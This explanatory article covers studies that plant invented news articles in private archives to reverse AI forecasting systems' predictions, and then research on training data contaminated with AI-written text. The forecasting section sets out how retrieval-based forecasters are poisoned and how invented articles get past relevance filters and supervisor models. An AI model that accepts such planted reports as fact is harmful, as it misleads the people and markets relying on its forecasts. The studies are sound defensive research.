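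Poor judgement about which pictures are fake does more damage when fakes are rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of the pictures an analyst sees are fake, and that she correctly identifies 62 per cent of the real ones and 62 per cent of the fakes. When a picture looks fake to her, the likelihood ratio is 0.62/0.38, or 1.6, which raises the probability that it is fake from 5 per cent to only about 8 per cent. If she discards every picture that looks fake, she will lose 38 per cent of her genuine pictures, and about 92 per cent of the pictures she discards will be genuine. Detection software can also flag genuine pictures as fake, and DW advises caution with it because of these known false positives.

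Experts can disagree about whether footage is genuine and never resolve the disagreement. In June 2025 Iranian state media broadcast what looked like security-camera video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in northern Tehran. Fact-checkers matched the buildings, compared the video with other verified footage and concluded it was genuine. One of them worked out the exact coordinates of the two strikes. But AI-detection specialists consulted by the WITNESS team thought somebody might have altered the video with AI, because it had blurred patches and the people and motorcycles didn't react naturally to the blast.

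Other evidence confirms that the strike happened and that it killed civilians, so nobody disputes either fact. The doubt is only about what the video alone could show, such as how the blast reached the people crossing the road. An analyst could therefore be nearly certain that the strike killed civilians and still give the video little weight.

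## What fabricated news does to AI forecasting systems

A person who reads that a regulator has just fined a company can look for the regulator's own announcement, but an AI forecasting system usually takes the report from its search results and turns it into a numerical forecast. In 2026, two research teams measured how much false reports change these forecasts. One tested small open models on a very large news archive, and the other tested stronger commercial models on much smaller archives. Both teams used private copies of the archives, so they did not put false articles on the web or affect any live system.

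### From a question to a probability

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested a common design with five steps:

1. A language model reads the question, its background and the rules for settling it, then writes five search queries.
2. A search model compares the queries with news articles from before the forecast date and returns the 20 closest in meaning.
3. The language model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system keeps the best ones.
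4. The model condenses each of these articles into bullet points.
5. The model reads the bullet points, lists reasons for both answers and gives a probability. The system repeats this step five times and reports the median.

None of these steps checks whether the reported events happened. Invented articles even received higher relevance ratings than genuine ones, averaging 5.8 compared with 3.4, because an article about the exact subject of a question is bound to look relevant.

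Larger systems search many times. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, runs ten agents that search and forecast separately. A supervisor model then reads their forecasts, looks into disagreements and can replace their average with its own figure if its confidence is high. A system from xAI averages eight separate forecasts by the company's Grok model.

### Small models and 17.4 million articles

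Lu and Zhang tested AI forecasting systems on 500 questions with known answers from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores AI forecasts against real outcomes. Their archive held 17.4 million English news articles from Common Crawl. For each question, they had a language model write articles supporting a chosen answer and added them to the archive. The forecasting systems used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than leading commercial models have.

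When a forecast put the probability of "yes" below 50 per cent, one invented article supporting "yes" moved it above 50 per cent in 56 per cent of cases. Five articles did so in 74 per cent of cases, and ten did so in 89 per cent.

Some forecasts would have crossed without one-sided content. When Lu and Zhang ran the same system twice, 12 per cent crossed by chance. In a control with five invented articles per question that gave equal weight to both answers, 30 per cent of eligible forecasts crossed to "yes". One-sided content therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. The control used five articles, so it doesn't show how much of the 56 per cent came from one-sided content.

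The control articles may also have leaned towards "yes". The printed example is about whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent, and its supposedly balanced text includes made-up subpoenas and a made-up reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion. If other control articles were like this, subtracting their effect understates the effect of the one-sided articles.

A second version of the forecaster, instructed to rely on base rates and distrust single-source reports, had a Brier score of 0.184 on the clean archive. Adding five articles that argued against its original answer worsened the score to 0.372. Adding five neutral articles instead worsened it to 0.227, so nearly a quarter of the damage occurred even without one-sided articles.

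These forecasters were poor to begin with. Only 15 per cent of the questions ended in "yes", so answering 15 per cent every time would have scored 0.127, better than 0.184. A real forecaster wouldn't have known that figure in advance, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, scored 0.074 on the same questions. The first version did worse with genuine news (0.250) than with no news (0.159). Its average forecast was 20 per cent when it found no articles and 46 per cent when it found three to five, as if coverage of a possible event made it more likely to happen. A system that responds to news this way is easy to mislead with fabricated articles, so the results may exaggerate the risk to better systems.

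The second version's instructions to be sceptical didn't help against the fabrications. Five invented articles moved 77 per cent of its eligible forecasts to "yes", compared with 74 per cent for the first version. The second version also kept at most five articles instead of ten, and its stricter relevance filter removed genuine articles at a higher rate than invented ones. On average, 3.7 of the articles it kept were invented.

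The average forecast rose by about 21 percentage points whether an article was labeled as coming from a major news agency, an obscure site or one of the archive's most frequent publishers. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores an article's source. But the label may never have reached the forecaster, because the system forecasts from bullet points and the instructions for writing them don't call for the publisher's name.

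### An invented article in front of stronger models

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked the models 183 questions about stock returns and 308 yes-or-no questions about sports, politics and economic data, mostly from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. For each question, they chose a direction in advance and had a language model write one article about an invented event that supported that direction.

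In the first test, the fabricated article was placed at the top of the five passages that each model read before forecasting. It reversed 82 per cent of the stock forecasts that had contradicted it. When the stock test was rerun with no new article, 17 per cent reversed. Grok 4.20 reversed 97 per cent of its opposing stock forecasts, while the other four models reversed between 75 and 87 per cent. On the market questions, the article reversed 74 per cent of opposing forecasts. The rate was 88 per cent on political questions but only 51 per cent on sports.

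As a control, the researchers replaced the fabricated article with a genuine one from the same period, in the same position. The genuine article changed the decision on 22 per cent of stock forecasts and 17 per cent of market questions, compared with 64 and 52 per cent for the fabricated one. Merely adding an article therefore can't explain most of the effect. These figures differ from the reversal rates because they count every change of decision, including changes to and from "no clear move" on stocks.

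The control doesn't show that models react more strongly to false news than to true news of the same importance. Its genuine articles were ones the system's own search had passed over, and most presumably reported nothing dramatic. In one example, an invented $2.5 billion fine changed the forecast for Disney's share price from a 1.4 per cent rise to a 2.4 per cent fall. A genuine report of such a fine ought to have a similar effect, so the models' mistake was to accept the event as real.

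### How often a system finds the article

A false article can affect a forecast only if the system finds it, so in a second test Zhang and Stadie added the article to the archive and let each system search normally. They compared a single-search forecaster with versions of the AIA Forecaster and xAI's system that they rebuilt from published descriptions. In the table, "Reversed" is the share of opposing forecasts that changed sides, whether or not the system found the article.

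| Questions | Single search: found | Single search: reversed | AIA: found | AIA: reversed | Grok: found | Grok: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic data | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

The single-search forecaster reversed a third of its opposing stock forecasts although it found the article only 17 per cent of the time. Most of those reversals were chance. Across all the stock questions, it reversed 76 per cent of opposing forecasts when it found the article and 20 per cent when it didn't, which predicts an overall rate of

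0.17 × 76 + 0.83 × 20 = 30 per cent

More than half of that comes from runs in which the article played no part. Chance matters less for the larger systems, because averaging several forecasts makes the result more stable. When the researchers re-ran a simpler system that took the median of eight forecasts, only 9 per cent reversed. The article therefore probably caused most of the AIA Forecaster's 33 per cent.

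The larger systems found the article so often mainly because they search more. A run counts as a find if at least one of the system's eight or ten agents found the article. Ten independent searches that each had a 17 per cent chance of success would find it in 84 per cent of runs, and each agent could search up to six times. But the other agents in a run may have missed the article, and an agent that found it also read about 20 other passages, which helps to explain why the final forecast often stayed the same.

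Averaging ten agents' forecasts can't correct a mistake they all make, and it protected some models much more than others. When every agent was shown the article, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54 per cent of opposing stock forecasts with three of the models and 96 per cent with Grok 4.20.

The 90 per cent figure may not hold on the live web. The archives contained only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, and real search engines also weigh a site's links and reputation. But a large archive alone offers little protection. Lu and Zhang's forecasters retrieved 84 per cent of the invented articles from among 17.4 million, although they looked at the top 20 results instead of the top five. A real search engine's crawler would also have to find the article first, a step both experiments skipped.

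### Why the models accept it

Zhang and Stadie gave four of the models each passage on its own and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98 per cent of the invented articles but also 46 per cent of the genuine ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an article is fabricated by only about 2.1. If one article in a hundred were fabricated, about 98 per cent of the flagged articles would be genuine. Both kinds of article describe events later than the models' training data, so they are equally unfamiliar to the models.

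The models could detect some difference between real and fabricated passages. When the researchers told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they chose the right one 94 per cent of the time. But this is a much easier task, because the models only had to compare the passages and had been told that one was fake, which a working forecaster wouldn't know.

The forecasting instructions warned that evidence might be unreliable and told the model to weigh it critically. This had little visible effect. In its written explanations, the model gave the invented event as a reason for 95 per cent of the single-search forecasts and questioned whether the event had happened in only 6 per cent.

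The AIA Forecaster's supervisor was more careful, noting in 29 per cent of runs with the article that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the system uses the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor has high confidence, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. In the 180 runs where the agents searched for themselves, the supervisor overrode them 15 times. Eleven of those changes moved the forecast towards the false article, which the supervisor's own searches had returned in all 11 cases.

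The test may somewhat understate how well the larger systems handle fabricated news, because the rebuilt versions could search only the news archive, while the live ones could look for the fine on the regulator's website. But the live systems might not check, since the models rarely questioned the event.

### Two false reports that disagree

If one report says a company has won a huge contract and another says it faces a huge lawsuit, a careful forecaster might become less sure which way its shares will move. Zhang and Stadie gave models pairs of fabricated articles like these. Because the models had to answer with a single number rather than a range, they measured caution by the proportion of forecasts too close to zero for an investor to act on.

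The share of forecasts that small was 68 per cent without any false articles, 30 per cent with one, and 31 per cent with two that contradicted each other. The second article changed the direction of many forecasts but didn't make them more cautious. Of the models' 614 explanations, 83 per cent mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction.

The order of the articles could change the direction of a forecast. For the chipmaker Texas Instruments, one model forecast a rise of 4.0 per cent when the contract article came first and a fall of 6.5 per cent when the lawsuit article did. The average effect was smaller, with the first position adding about 9 percentage points to the chance that the forecast followed an article. The AIA Forecaster's agents often took opposite sides and partly cancelled each other out. Of its forecasts, 61 per cent were too small to act on, compared with 76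 per cent when there were no false articles.

### When average accuracy hides the damage

The single-search forecasters in Zhang and Stadie's stock test predicted the right direction 48 per cent of the time with clean sources and 52 per cent with the fabricated article, a difference that chance could explain. The average conceals two large changes:

| Direction the article supported | Right with clean sources | Right with the article |
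|---|---|---|
| Turned out wrong | 50% | 15% |
| Turned out right | 46% | 86% |

The researchers had chosen the directions without knowing how the shares would move, so about half turned out right and the gains in accuracy cancelled the losses. Someone watching only the forecaster's average accuracy would not have noticed that its forecasts now mostly followed the fabricated article.

This cancelling depends on the forecaster having little skill to begin with. Suppose a forecaster is right 70 per cent of the time, false articles support the right answer half the time, and they reverse its forecasts at the rates in this test. Its accuracy would fall to about 52 per cent, which anyone tracking its accuracy would notice. Zhang and Stadie's warning therefore applies most clearly to questions like short-term share prices, where forecasters do little better than chance.

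False articles can also improve a forecaster's score. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, five articles supporting "no" improved the second forecaster's Brier score slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177, because the answer to most questions was "no" and the forecaster had been predicting "yes" too readily. Five articles supporting "yes" worsened the score to 0.432.

Leaked answers are a separate problem, and they make forecasting systems look better than they are. Researchers often test these systems on past questions and limit searches to pages from before a certain date, but those pages may have changed since. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested about 390 past questions and found at least one page with major later information for 71 per cent of them on Google and 81 per cent on DuckDuckGo. One 2016 article, for example, came with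 a link to news of a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. On 93 questions where at least one page gave away the answer, giving a model strongly leaking pages improved its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.11. The average gain across all questions would be smaller. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) adds that a modern search engine may favour old pages whose importance became clear only later. Both planted-news experiments reduced these search problems by using fixed archives instead of live search. The model may also have learned the answer in training. The usual check is to compare its scores before and after its training cutoff, but *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that four of five models failed this check even on questions they couldn't have memorised.

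### What carries over to ordinary contamination

Both experiments started with a false article about the very question that the system had to answer. Most AI-written pages are nothing like that. Suppose that one political question in fifty attracts such an article, and that the article contradicts half of the forecasts. At the AIA Forecaster's reversal rate of 63 per cent, only about 0.6 per cent of all its political forecasts would change sides. (The one in fifty is an illustration, because neither study measured how often such articles appear.)

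Lu and Zhang's neutral articles come closer to ordinary contamination. They worsened the Brier scores of all three forecasters by between 0.02 and 0.04. A content farm that writes about every possible event might have a similar effect on a system that treats coverage of an event as a sign that it will happen. But the neutral articles were still about the exact question and contained invented facts.

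Zhang and Stadie also took 46 genuine articles and changed one fact in each to favour a chosen direction. After a model read the altered article, 32 per cent of the forecasts that had pointed the other way reversed, compared with 17 per cent in a plain re-run on the stock questions. A language model that garbles a figure while rewriting a story could cause the same kind of error, though most accidental errors wouldn't affect a forecast.

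The effect of accurate rewrites is harder to assess, because neither Lu and Zhang nor Zhang and Stadie tested copies of true reports. Lu and Zhang's forecasts rose with the number of articles, which suggests that their system would overcount a true story that ten sites had copied, but the articles they added each covered a question from a different angle instead of repeating one another. In Zhang and Stadie's single-search system, putting eight reworded versions of a false article in the archive instead of one barely changed how often the system found the story (28 per cent against 21) or how many forecasts reversed. That system read only five passages, and one that reads dozens could take in more copies.

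Genuine coverage offers some protection, so the risk is greatest on topics that have little of it. On market questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, the single search found the false article only 5 per cent of the time because many real price reports ranked above it. Models that did read the false article reversed 88 per cent of the forecasts that had contradicted it.

Longer horizons also weakened the effect. On a separate set of stock questions from ForecastBench, one article reversed 72 per cent of opposing seven-day forecasts but only 54 per cent of opposing 30-day forecasts. Lu and Zhang similarly found the smallest effect on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which tend to have longer horizons and more detailed rules.

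### Human readers and markets

Neither team showed its articles to human forecasters, so the experiments can't show whether people would have done better. The closest evidence comes from investors. In *Fake News* (2019), Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner studied 171 fake articles, covering 47 companies, that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had identified in an investigation of paid stock promotion. People wrote these articles years before ChatGPT was released, and nothing in the comments suggested that readers could tell which ones were fake.

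Share prices of the smallest companies rose by an average of 8 per cent over the six months after a fake article. They then fell within a year to slightly below their starting level. Large companies' prices didn't react. The small companies also tended to issue press releases around the same time, so the articles may not have caused the whole rise.

*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, which also used the SEC's crackdown, found a milder reaction. Fake articles moved prices less than legitimate ones did, as if the market had partly discounted them. Individual commenters still couldn't identify the fakes, and the website's editors did only modestly better. Trading volume rose less after fake articles than after genuine ones, whereas Kogan and colleagues found that it rose more, perhaps because the studies used different genuine articles for comparison.

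The evidence is more consistent about which companies are vulnerable. Fedorova, Ledyaeva and Stepanov (2026), in *The ripple effect*, found that negative fake news had a stronger effect on shares that are harder to trade, and during uncertain periods. A University of Colorado article (2025) reports that companies with complicated accounts and little guidance about future results are easier targets. A forecasting system would also have less genuine coverage of such companies to check a false report against.

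A false headline can still move large markets sharply for a few minutes. On 7 April 2025, one claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'* (Jones, 2025) reports that US shares gained an estimated $2.4 trillion and lost it again within minutes. The claim seems to have begun as a misreading of a television interview, and the earliest post that Jones's team found came from an account with about 800 followers. Many investors use software that reads headlines and trades on them, according to a report linked by Axios.

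The price rise then made the headline seem more credible. The business channel CNBC repeated it on air while trying to explain why shares were going up, which pushed prices up further. The headline, the television report and the rally all stemmed from one false claim, although they seemed to corroborate one another.

Prediction markets have reacted to false claims too. In November 2025 the Polymarket price of a bet that the company Strategy would sell some of its bitcoin rose from about 3 per cent to as much as 45 per cent. Protos' *Traders earned 10x on fake news that Strategy sold bitcoin* traces the rumour to a screenshot that showed ordinary transfers in red, which people mistook for sales. Under Bayes' rule, the screenshot would justify that rise only if it was about 26 times as likely to appear when a sale was coming as when one wasn't.

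A fake poll had less effect in August 2026. A 21-year-old published invented figures for the Los Angeles mayoral race under the name Median Strategies, and several news organisations reported them as real. The mayor, Karen Bass, who led in the poll, shared it on social media. In Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), a spokesman for Kalshi said that its markets "barely reacted at all" and called them a filter for misinformation. Kalshi has an interest in that conclusion. Traders may also have ignored the poll because they had never heard of the pollster, in which case they might still react to a false report under a familiar name.

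Some of those traders are now forecasting systems. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes a surge in AI bots on Polymarket that use news and market signals to forecast outcomes. If those bots read the same false article as another forecasting system, the market price may move towards that system's forecast, but the agreement would not be independent evidence for it.

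## What happens when new models are trained on AI-written text

Readers can discard a false article once somebody exposes it, but removing a claim that a model learned in training is much harder. Developers train new models largely on web text, and AI has now written or revised about a quarter of crawled pages. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how this affects later models. Some proved that errors keep growing from one model to the next, others that errors level off, and others that even a little synthetic data does lasting damage. These results can all be right because the researchers made different assumptions about what happens to older human text and measured different kinds of harm.

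### How errors build up from one model to the next

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, brought the problem to wide attention. The paper describes a chain of models in which the first learns from human data and each later model learns from the output of the one before it. Each model inherits the previous one's errors and adds its own, which come from three sources. A model's output is a finite sample, so it can miss rare cases by chance. The next model may be too limited to represent everything in that sample. Training is also imperfect, so the model may not learn even what it could represent.

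*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier version of the paper that divides the process into two stages. In early model collapse, models lose information about rare cases. In late model collapse, they blur together things that used to be distinct, until their output barely resembles the original data.

Sampling error alone can make rare facts vanish. Suppose a collection has a million documents, and each new version consists of a million documents drawn at random from the previous one, with repeats allowed. A fact found in only one document has a 37 per cent chance of missing the next version, and once lost it can't return. After ten versions, there is an 84 per cent chance that it is gone. The chance is about 18 per cent for a fact that started in ten documents and practically zero for one that started in a hundred.

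Something similar happens with numbers. Suppose you draw 100 values from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. You then fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. You draw 100 values from the new curve, fit another, and repeat.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. That mean lies in the middle of the sample, so the distances come out slightly too small. With 100 values, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent each time:

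expected variance after k generations = (1 − 1/100)^k

After 100 generations, the average variance is about 0.37. The median is lower, at about 0.13, because a few chains keep most of their variance and pull the average up.

Extreme values become much rarer. At the start, about one value in 740 is above 3. If the variance fell to 0.37 and the mean stayed at 0, about one in 2.8 million would be. But the mean also drifts, and after 100 generations it is typically about 0.8 from its true value. The final curve is therefore too narrow and in the wrong place, and anyone who used it to forecast would be overconfident.

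Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance corrects the shrinkage in expected variance, which then stays at 1. The median variance still falls to about 0.36 after 100 generations, and the mean now drifts without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this drift is why the error in Shumailov's version of the example keeps growing. Rare values also disappear, but that is a separate problem.

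Larger samples slow this down. With a million values instead of 100, the expected variance would fall by only 0.01 per cent over 100 generations. Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at how many generations of random copying it takes to reduce a collection to a single item. That number grows with the size of the sample, and they conclude that for a collection as large as the web, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

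That is reassuring about total collapse but not about the loss of rare facts. In the example with a million documents, it would take more than a million generations to reduce the collection to a single document, but most facts that started in only one document would be gone within ten generations.

### Keeping the old data

The chain in these examples throws away all earlier data at every step. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that synthetic text on the web accumulates alongside human text instead of replacing it. They compared accumulation with replacement, first in experiments and then in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs.

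The first regression model learns from T real examples whose answers include random noise with variance σ². It then generates answers for the next model, with fresh noise of the same size. The first model's expected error is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each synthetic dataset replaces the previous data, the nth model's error is n × E₁. If the datasets accumulate, it is

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

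The nth dataset makes up 1/n of the nth model's training data, so its noise is scaled by 1/n in the result and adds 1/n² to the squared error. The sum of these additions never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

The table compares what these formulas imply for a tenth model. Its last row assumes that the first dataset has far more examples than inputs.

| What the tenth model learns from | Error compared with the first model's |
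|---|---|
| The newest synthetic dataset only | 10 times |
| Synthetic data only, but ten times as much | about 2.9 times |
| The real dataset and nine synthetic ones | 1.55 times |
| Ten real datasets | about 0.1 times |

In the second row, each generation gets a larger dataset but no real data. The larger datasets slow the growth of the error, but only keeping the real data stops it from growing without limit. The last two rows show that synthetic data increases the error even when developers keep all the data. Adding nine synthetic datasets raised the error by 55 per cent, whereas nine more real ones would have cut it by about 90 per cent.

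*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the same limit to a large family of statistical models when the datasets are large. The proof also assumes that the inputs come from the same known distribution each time and that the model has the right form. It therefore covers sampling error but not the errors of a model that is too limited for its task. On the web, the inputs also change, because AI tools affect which subjects people write about as well as what they write.

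Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. When new stories replaced old ones, the models' errors on test stories rose with each generation. By the eighth generation, the largest model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". When the stories accumulated instead, the errors stayed level or fell. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment began with AI-written text. It tests whether models can keep reproducing a simple starting collection, and is weaker evidence of what would happen to the much greater variety of human writing.

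The results for pictures were less encouraging. The researchers trained a series of models on 200,000 photographs of faces. Keeping the original photographs as generated pictures were added prevented the worst outcome and slowed the rise in error, but error still rose. The later models still produced both men and women, but seemed to have stopped producing less common features such as glasses and accessories.

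### Why a small synthetic share can matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked what happens when a developer trains a single model on a mixture of real and synthetic data and keeps enlarging the dataset. In their simplest case, with n examples, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how much the rule behind the synthetic answers differs from the real one. More data shrinks the first part but not the second, so beyond a certain point, adding more of the same mixture no longer helps. The researchers call this strong model collapse and report that it can happen even when only 1 per cent of the data is synthetic.

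Lasting damage can still be very small. At a share of 1 per cent, the permanent part of the error is 0.0001 × c², and at 24 per cent it is 576 times as large. If the synthetic data follows exactly the same rule as the real data, c is zero and the synthetic data does no lasting harm. Human text with a consistent slant would do the same damage as equally slanted AI text, because the formula doesn't include authorship.

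Giving synthetic data less weight in training reduces the harm, but developers must first know which data is synthetic. In theoretical analysis, poor synthetic data often harms larger models more than smaller ones, although it may harm very large models less.

The evidence from actual language models is weaker than the proof. Dohmatob and colleagues mixed children's stories with stories written by a small GPT-2 model and trained similar models on the mixture. With synthetic stories included, the models improved more slowly as the amount of text grew. The team expects that improvement would eventually plateau, or at least become very slow.

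### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Three concern average error, which can rise sharply, rise at all, or grow without limit. Four describe how a model's output changes:

- It loses nearly all its variety.
- It blurs or drops whole categories.
- It loses rare cases.
- It includes things that the real data never would.

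The last definition is a change in how much a model gains from extra data.

Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse because they defined the term differently. The graph shows an image model's error doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off. The team that ran the experiment counted the increase as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

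Much the same explanation reconciles the main results, which seem to conflict. Errors grow without limit if developers discard all the real data and level off if they keep it. A model whose error has leveled off can still be much worse than one trained on the same amount of real data, as the last two rows of the table show. Its average error can also stay the same while it loses information about rare cases.

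Schaeffer and colleagues predict that average error won't grow catastrophically, because developers keep old data and are getting better at filtering new data. They still expect models to lose some rare material, but say it is unclear how much or how fast. Schaeffer and one of his co-authors also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so the two papers shouldn't be treated as independent.

Most of this research follows a single line of models, but real models learn from text that many other models wrote. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) studied networks of models in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* and found that errors stay under control if every model gets information from a reliable source, either directly or through other models. A model that learns only from itself collapses. In the paper's example, so does a second model that learns from it, even though the second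 also has a reliable source. A developer who keeps some human text is therefore not fully protected if other training text comes from a model with no reliable source.

### When synthetic text helps

The largest test of synthetic training text found that it can be useful. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used unfiltered web text from Common Crawl and two kinds of synthetic text. For the first, a language model rewrote web pages, either in a clear style like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers. For the second, a model wrote textbook chapters about keywords from the web.

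Models trained only on AI-rewritten web pages did no better than models trained on ordinary web text. But when the training set was large, models trained on a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same test score five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30 per cent.

Models trained only on textbook chapters had clearly higher errors than models trained on web text. Models trained on a mixture that was two-thirds chapters also did worse than those trained on web text alone. The paper says that textbook text often hurts even when most of the mixture is human text, but its main results are more favourable. A model trained on one-third chapters overtook one trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens.

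The difference probably arises because a model that rewrites a web page starts with the facts on that page, whereas a model that writes a textbook chapter from a keyword has to supply most of the facts itself. Text from a more capable model with 70 billion parameters was no better for training than text from one with 8 billion, and was sometimes worse.

Kang and colleagues fitted curves to their results to estimate the lowest error each mixture could reach with unlimited data and model size. Nearly every mixture with synthetic text had a lower estimate than web text alone. Dohmatob's result, in which synthetic data permanently limits how far error can fall, may differ because its real data follows the same distribution as the test data. Kang's web text came straight from the crawl, and the test used other collections, including Wikipedia articles. Rewriting may have helped mainly by cleaning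 up bad pages, and it might help less if the web text had already been well filtered.

These experiments covered only one round of training, so they don't show what happens after many rounds. The team judged the models mainly by how well they predicted ordinary text. It didn't test in depth whether the models had learned false facts, and it warns that synthetic text could introduce them.

Synthetic text that a developer chooses also differs from unlabelled synthetic text on the web. Kang and colleagues knew which pages were synthetic, which model had written them and from what source material, and they could change the share if it did harm. A developer who uses a web crawl usually knows none of this. So the best share of 30 per cent doesn't show that a crawl in which AI wrote 24 per cent of pages is safe. Some of those pages are rewrites of real reports, like Kang's more useful material,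 but others, such as the website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, describe things that don't exist.

### What turns up in real training collections

Collections of South Slavic web pages show how quickly this material can change. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) compares web crawls from 2021 and 2022 with crawls from 2024 in seven languages, including Bulgarian, Croatian and Slovenian. After duplicates and very short texts were removed, people checked the websites that supplied the most text and rejected the bad ones. The rejected websites accounted for 1 per cent of texts in the earlier crawls and 15 per cent in the later ones.

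The team thinks text-generation tools are the likely cause, but it didn't measure how many texts a language model had written, and the bad sites also included ones with machine translation or badly garbled characters. The comparison with the first crawls may not be quite fair, because people had checked only Slovenian and Croatian sites for those. The 15 per cent could also be too low for bad text overall, since people checked only the 250 largest sites and AI text is more common on small ones.

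In the same crawls, on average, only 27 per cent of the earlier texts turned up again later, and 82 per cent of the later texts were new. Some of the missing pages may still have been online, because a crawler doesn't find everything. But a developer who uses only the newest crawl comes closer to replacing old data than the accumulation theory assumes. Keeping older crawls as well does accumulate data, and for these languages combining the two sets gives 57 million texts instead of 38 million.

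Some opponents of AI deliberately contaminate crawls by running websites that feed crawlers endless pages of machine-made nonsense. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found 564 different pages of synthetic text from three such sources in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. They also searched FineWeb, a public training collection filtered from Common Crawl, for pages from one of the sites. Two crawls from 2025 had captured 36 of the site's pages, and one of those pages had made it into FineWeb, among more than 443 million documents.

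A single page of nonsense among that many documents is very unlikely to affect a model's general ability. But the search covered only one known site, so it doesn't show how much other nonsense FineWeb contains. The team also didn't train a model to see whether such pages do any harm.

Developers could also test a whole collection of text before using it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares a collection with text from before language models were common. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly frequency falls among the rarer phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It combines these measures into a score for how far the collection is from the older text, adjusting for how much each measure normally varies and how closely the three are correlated.

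The score ranked test collections by their level of contamination, even when the method had been developed without output from the kind of model that wrote the synthetic text. But a simple way of setting the alarm threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, and the researchers had to replace it. In small-scale tests, they found no loss of accuracy when a model was trained further on contaminated text. Removing more text than was contaminated risked doing harm, so a developer who filters too aggressively could lose useful human text to solve a problem that might not have affected the model.

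### An epidemic as an analogy

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, treats contamination like an infectious disease. Contaminated models "infect" collections of text, and those collections infect new models. As in epidemiology, a reproduction number (R₀) above 1 means that contamination keeps spreading. It depends on how quickly text and models become contaminated (the two β rates), how quickly people clean them up (γ) and how quickly they go out of use (μ), with D for data and M for models:

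R₀ = √[β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M))]

Wang's optimistic, middle and pessimistic scenarios give values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63. Wang calls these values illustrative, and they are not measurements. One of the rates comes from a trend fitted to just six figures for how common AI text is. Wang's paper also cites an estimate that up to 74 per cent of new pages contain AI text, the same share as in Ahrefs' doubtful count.

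Small changes can reverse the conclusion. In the optimistic scenario, raising the monthly clean-up rate for data from 0.20 to 0.25 brings R₀ just below 1, so contamination would eventually die out. The disease comparison also treats each model or data collection as either clean or infected, although real contamination is a matter of degree.

Wang's experiments with the small model GPT-2 provide more direct evidence. Over repeated rounds of training, distinct two-word sequences fell from 68% to 38% of the total. Mixing text from several models reduced the damage slightly when all the training data was synthetic, but not when half of it was real. The amount of synthetic text mattered more than the number of models that wrote it.

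### Comparing models from different years

A more direct test of web contamination would be to train identical models on crawls from different years, using equal amounts of text and the same filters. Researchers would need to test the models on facts that were already well known before the earliest crawl, because newer crawls contain more about recent events.

The South Slavic crawls would suit such a test because the team collected them in much the same way before and after ChatGPT's release. However, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues compared the texts, not models trained on them. Their figures show that the later crawls needed much more cleaning, but they don't show whether training on those crawls would produce a worse model.

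### Rare events and recent facts

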